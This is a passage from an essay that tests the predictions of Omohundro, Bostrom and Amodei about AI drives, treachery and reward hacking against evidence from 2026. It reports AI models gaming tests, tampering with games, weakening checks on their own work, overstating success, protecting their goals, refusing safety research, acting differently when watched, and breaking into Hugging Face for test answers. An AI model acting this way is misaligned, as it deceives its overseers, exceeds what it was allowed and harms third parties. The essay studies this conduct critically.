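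Bostrom's argument doesn't need anecdotes either. If an AI has goals that its overseers would oppose, understands that they could stop it, and plans far enough ahead to wait until they can't, it will cooperate, at least for a while. Sceptics usually accept the inference but doubt that real systems will meet the conditions, especially the first.

### Armstrong and colleagues on Omohundro's claim

Omohundro's derivation has been examined most closely. In *AI prediction case study 5* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh split his thesis into a weak claim that an AI of ordinary design *could* develop these drives and a strong claim that it very probably *would*.

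They thought the weak claim was nearly certain. A machine whose only goal is to play chess well could improve itself, gather resources and protect its goal, and each step would make it better at chess. Its programming would not prevent this unless someone had given it an unusual or specially tailored goal.

The strong claim, that the drives are nearly universal, needs more support. Armstrong and colleagues used people as a test case, assuming that an AI could have any motivation a person can. If the drives were nearly universal, people should have them too. Yet few people work at becoming more rational, and some give up mental ability for other pleasures. A reader of the post objected that these are not counterexamples, because people want money in order to spend it, and paying for a holiday in Tahiti doesn't prove that the traveller never wanted money. The reader has a point, since Omohundro's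 drives concern means, not ends. But if other wants so easily outweigh the drives in people, the drives might be just as weak in some machines.

Omohundro also expected AI systems to rewrite their goals as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and to maximise its expected value. He relied on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, according to which others can exploit any decision-maker who does not behave in this way, so that it predictably loses assets for nothing. Armstrong and colleagues gave several reasons why a system might not bother:

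- Calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computing power, so a real system would get only part of the benefit.
- A system that rewrote its goals as a formula might permanently lose any value it had left out, and it could see this danger in advance.
- People are exploitable in theory but rarely lose money to the same trick again and again. An AI that was equally careful would feel little pressure to change.
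- Competition would increase the pressure, but a group of agents could also agree not to become strict maximisers.

Even if a system became a maximiser, the strong claim would need two further assumptions. The first is that such systems are alike enough for general statements about them to hold, perhaps because their goals are simpler than human morality. The second is that the drives are strong enough for these systems to sacrifice other things to them.

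Armstrong and colleagues suggested that Omohundro's paper might still be useful as a simplified model, like an economist's supply and demand curves, even if no real AI matches it. They also gave his thesis some credit because critics kept proposing easy ways to remove the danger and its defenders could always find a flaw. That is weak evidence for the strong claim, because a proposed fix can fail even if the danger is rare.

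Their distinction between the weak and strong claims limits how much the GLM-5.3 evidence can add. If the weak claim already had a probability of 0.98, no evidence, however novel, could raise it by more than 0.02. The strong claim's probability could rise further, but that claim is about what most systems would do, and Højmark and Newman found the reasoning occasionally, in one model, while reading many transcripts. Their finding is striking mainly because nobody prompted the model to reason that way.

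### Did later incidents fix the details or test the core?

In Worrall's terms, a later incident that only fills in a detail the claim left open gives conditional support. An incident supports the core of the claim only if it tests that core.

| Core claim | Details left open | A result that would test the core |
|---|---|---|
| Systems under strong pressure to score well will exploit gaps between the score and the aim | Which systems, how often, how badly | Whether cheating rises when honest work stops paying |
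| Goal-seeking systems tend to protect themselves and their goals | What counts as goal-seeking, how strong the tendency is, what counteracts it | Whether goal-seeking systems with no countermeasures usually do it |
| A system with goals its overseers would oppose will cooperate until it can win | Which systems have such goals, when they are strong enough | Whether one system behaves better solely because it thinks people are watching |

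Most of the published rates only add detail to the claim about gaming. Nobody predicted 0.8 percent for one model and 62.8 percent for another, and the claim would still have held if the two rates had been swapped. The rates also vary greatly with circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents from six models. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, with no example to copy. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44 percent for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent for the rest.

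The influence of examples was a discovery, but it didn't follow from the core, because Amodei and his co-authors explained reward hacking by what the reward favours, not by agents copying one another.

The core does imply that, whatever the usual rate of cheating, models should cheat more when honest work becomes harder and the loophole stays open, because the loophole becomes relatively more attractive. The relation between the two slit experiments likewise held for any wavelength. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an extreme case in which Palisade Research told models to beat a chess program far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88 percent of its runs and never won normally. The earlier o1-preview tried to tamper in 36 percent of 123 runs. In AISI's tests, one of the most persistent cheats was a model facing a task that AISI had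 accidentally made impossible. Rogero also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, in which models that did not cheat on standard tasks sometimes did so on harder versions.

This counts towards the core by Worrall's standard. Popper would have been less impressed, because people also cheat more when they are stuck, so anyone who expected AI agents to act like people would have predicted this too. AISI also warns that task difficulty doesn't fully explain the July incident. In some of those runs, the agent had all the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly.

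Amodei and his co-authors made a riskier prediction when they expected reward hacking to become more common as systems grew more complex. The results so far are mixed. AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating. Rogero lists three studies with differing results. In the first, more capable models cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. The second found the same pattern, except for Anthropic's Claude models. In the third, more capable models cheated less. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model on one set of software tasks, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest rate on Gray Swan's list.

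A defender can attribute a low rate of cheating to developers training their newest models not to cheat. Developers probably have been doing this, as Amodei and his co-authors wanted. But if a high rate confirms the claim and a low rate shows only that developers worked hard, the expected rise is no longer a prediction. Researchers can check the defender's explanation independently, as astronomers checked the overheated mirror in 1919, by comparing the same model before and after its training against cheating.

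### Claims that fit too many results

Omohundro's phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" creates the same difficulty. If a system lets people change its goals, someone can always say that its designers must have counteracted the tendency to protect them. He meant the phrase as advice to designers, and his claim can be tested if researchers say in advance which systems have countermeasures. Otherwise, each system that fails to protect its goals is just counted as one that had countermeasures, much as each fossil just added a detail to Gosse's account of creation.

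Bostrom's claim has a more awkward problem, since it predicts good behaviour, which is also what a harmless system would show. Suppose that a treacherous model would pass a certain safety test 95 percent of the time and a harmless one 99 percent. If the chance that a model is treacherous was 10 percent before the test, then after a pass it is

0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.096

Passing a test is slight evidence against treachery. It can't be evidence for treachery unless treacherous models pass more often than harmless ones. So the improvement in the newer Claude models does not support Bostrom by itself, and whether it supports him at all depends on why they improved. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of being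 tested.

Comparing old models with new ones can't settle this, because they differ in many ways. A better experiment would use one model and vary only the signs that someone is watching. AISI came fairly close when it told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no part in the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. That is alarming, but it isn't what Bostrom described, because the model did not save its bad behaviour for when it thought nobody was testing it.

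Another result conflicts with the details of Bostrom's account. He expected a treacherous AI to cooperate more as it got smarter, until it was ready to strike. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), that model attacked more often than its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A defender can reply that GPT-6 Astra has no hidden goals, so Bostrom's claim doesn't cover it. That reply is fair, but it means that neither result is much evidence for or against the core of his account.

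Using Omohundro's and Bostrom's claims together makes matters worse, because supporters can then count opposite results as successes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and confirmed no case, though two of the models often refused to do the research. Someone could have called sabotage a success for Omohundro, and could call its absence a success for Bostrom, on the grounds that the models avoided sabotage because they were being tested. Popper criticized Adler's followers for the same kind of reasoning. Neither claim requires anyone to argue this way, but supporters need to say beforehand which result they expect.

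### The best case on each side

Rogero, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, sees a single development from the boat that circled for points to the attacks of 2026. In July of that year, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to get the answers to a test. On this reading, designers have repeatedly rewarded something they could measure and got something they didn't want, first from evolved creatures, then from game-playing programs and now from language models. One short argument, published before any of these systems existed, covers all three cases, and Whewell thought that explaining different kinds of cases counted in a theory's favour.

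The argument explains the early cases and the new ones equally well, but it is less informative about how serious the consequences will be. None of the papers derived a break-in at Hugging Face from the nature of optimisation. Believers can therefore learn from the incident how severe gaming can get, but it doesn't confirm a prediction of that severity.

Sceptics can point out that the alarming cases are rare and come from unusual conditions. AISI had switched off the filters, left the internet open and, in some runs, misworded the task so that it appeared impossible to solve within the rules. When Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, it found four known incidents, all from tests by one outside partner, and nothing else as bad. AISI itself also raises the possibility that some apparent cheating may be honest confusion about the rules. If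 Gray Swan's best model cheats in fewer than one run in a hundred, gaming looks like a fault that engineers can reduce, which Amodei and his co-authors had allowed for.

Rarity counts against claims about frequency, but not against the claim that strong optimisation finds gaps. Some of the evidence also comes from real use rather than artificial tests. Rogero cites a study by the company Transluce of real coding sessions, nearly 2 percent of which contained severe cases of agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. The sceptics have a much stronger case against the other two claims, because the findings are few and each can plausibly be explained without hidden or self-protecting goals.

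### Models that have read the predictions

Language models learn from collections of text that very probably include Omohundro's paper, discussions of Bostrom's book and many stories about scheming machines. A model that learns to continue such text might act like the AIs in it. Its behaviour would then match the predictions because people had published them.

Suppose that one of the investment advisers has a large following, and that when he forecasts a slump, his clients all sell their shipping shares and the slump follows. Nobody knew about the slump beforehand, he wasn't trying to explain it, and he neither used it nor needed it to build his theory. It is novel by every definition, because the definitions are meant only to rule out facts that influenced the theory. But it is no evidence that he understands the shipping market, since his forecast helped cause the slump.

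His forecast was still correct, and a client who ignored it lost money. Similarly, if models protect their goals because they were trained on text saying that AI systems do, they still protect their goals. But this behavior would not support Omohundro's reasons for predicting it, and developers might be able to solve the problem by changing the training text.

This complication barely affects the claim about gaming, because the bicycle program, Sims's creatures and the CoastRunners boat did not learn from text. Rogero mentions another case that avoids it. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to spot pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's story of the tanks.

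The other two claims have no such protection. GLM-5.3 and the Claude models are all language models, so what they have read may have contaminated the new evidence. Ofria's organisms had read nothing and still behaved differently under inspection, but they had no goals to hide, and they did so before Bostrom wrote, so their behavior is not new evidence for his claim.

In a longer version of their report, Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning grew out of reinforcement learning, which had led the model to think a great deal about how to earn reward. If so, the stories were not the main cause. But they based this guess on reading transcripts, and both explanations could be true, since a model could learn the idea from its training text and reinforcement learning could then strengthen it. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models cannot learn the answers in training,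 but this does not stop models from learning about cheating in general from other text.

Researchers could train two copies of a model, leaving writing about AI risk out of one copy's training data, and compare how they behave. The filtering would be difficult because the ideas also appear in novels, news reports and jokes. If the filtering worked and that copy still protected its goals, the result would support Omohundro's argument in a way that results from models trained on the usual text cannot.
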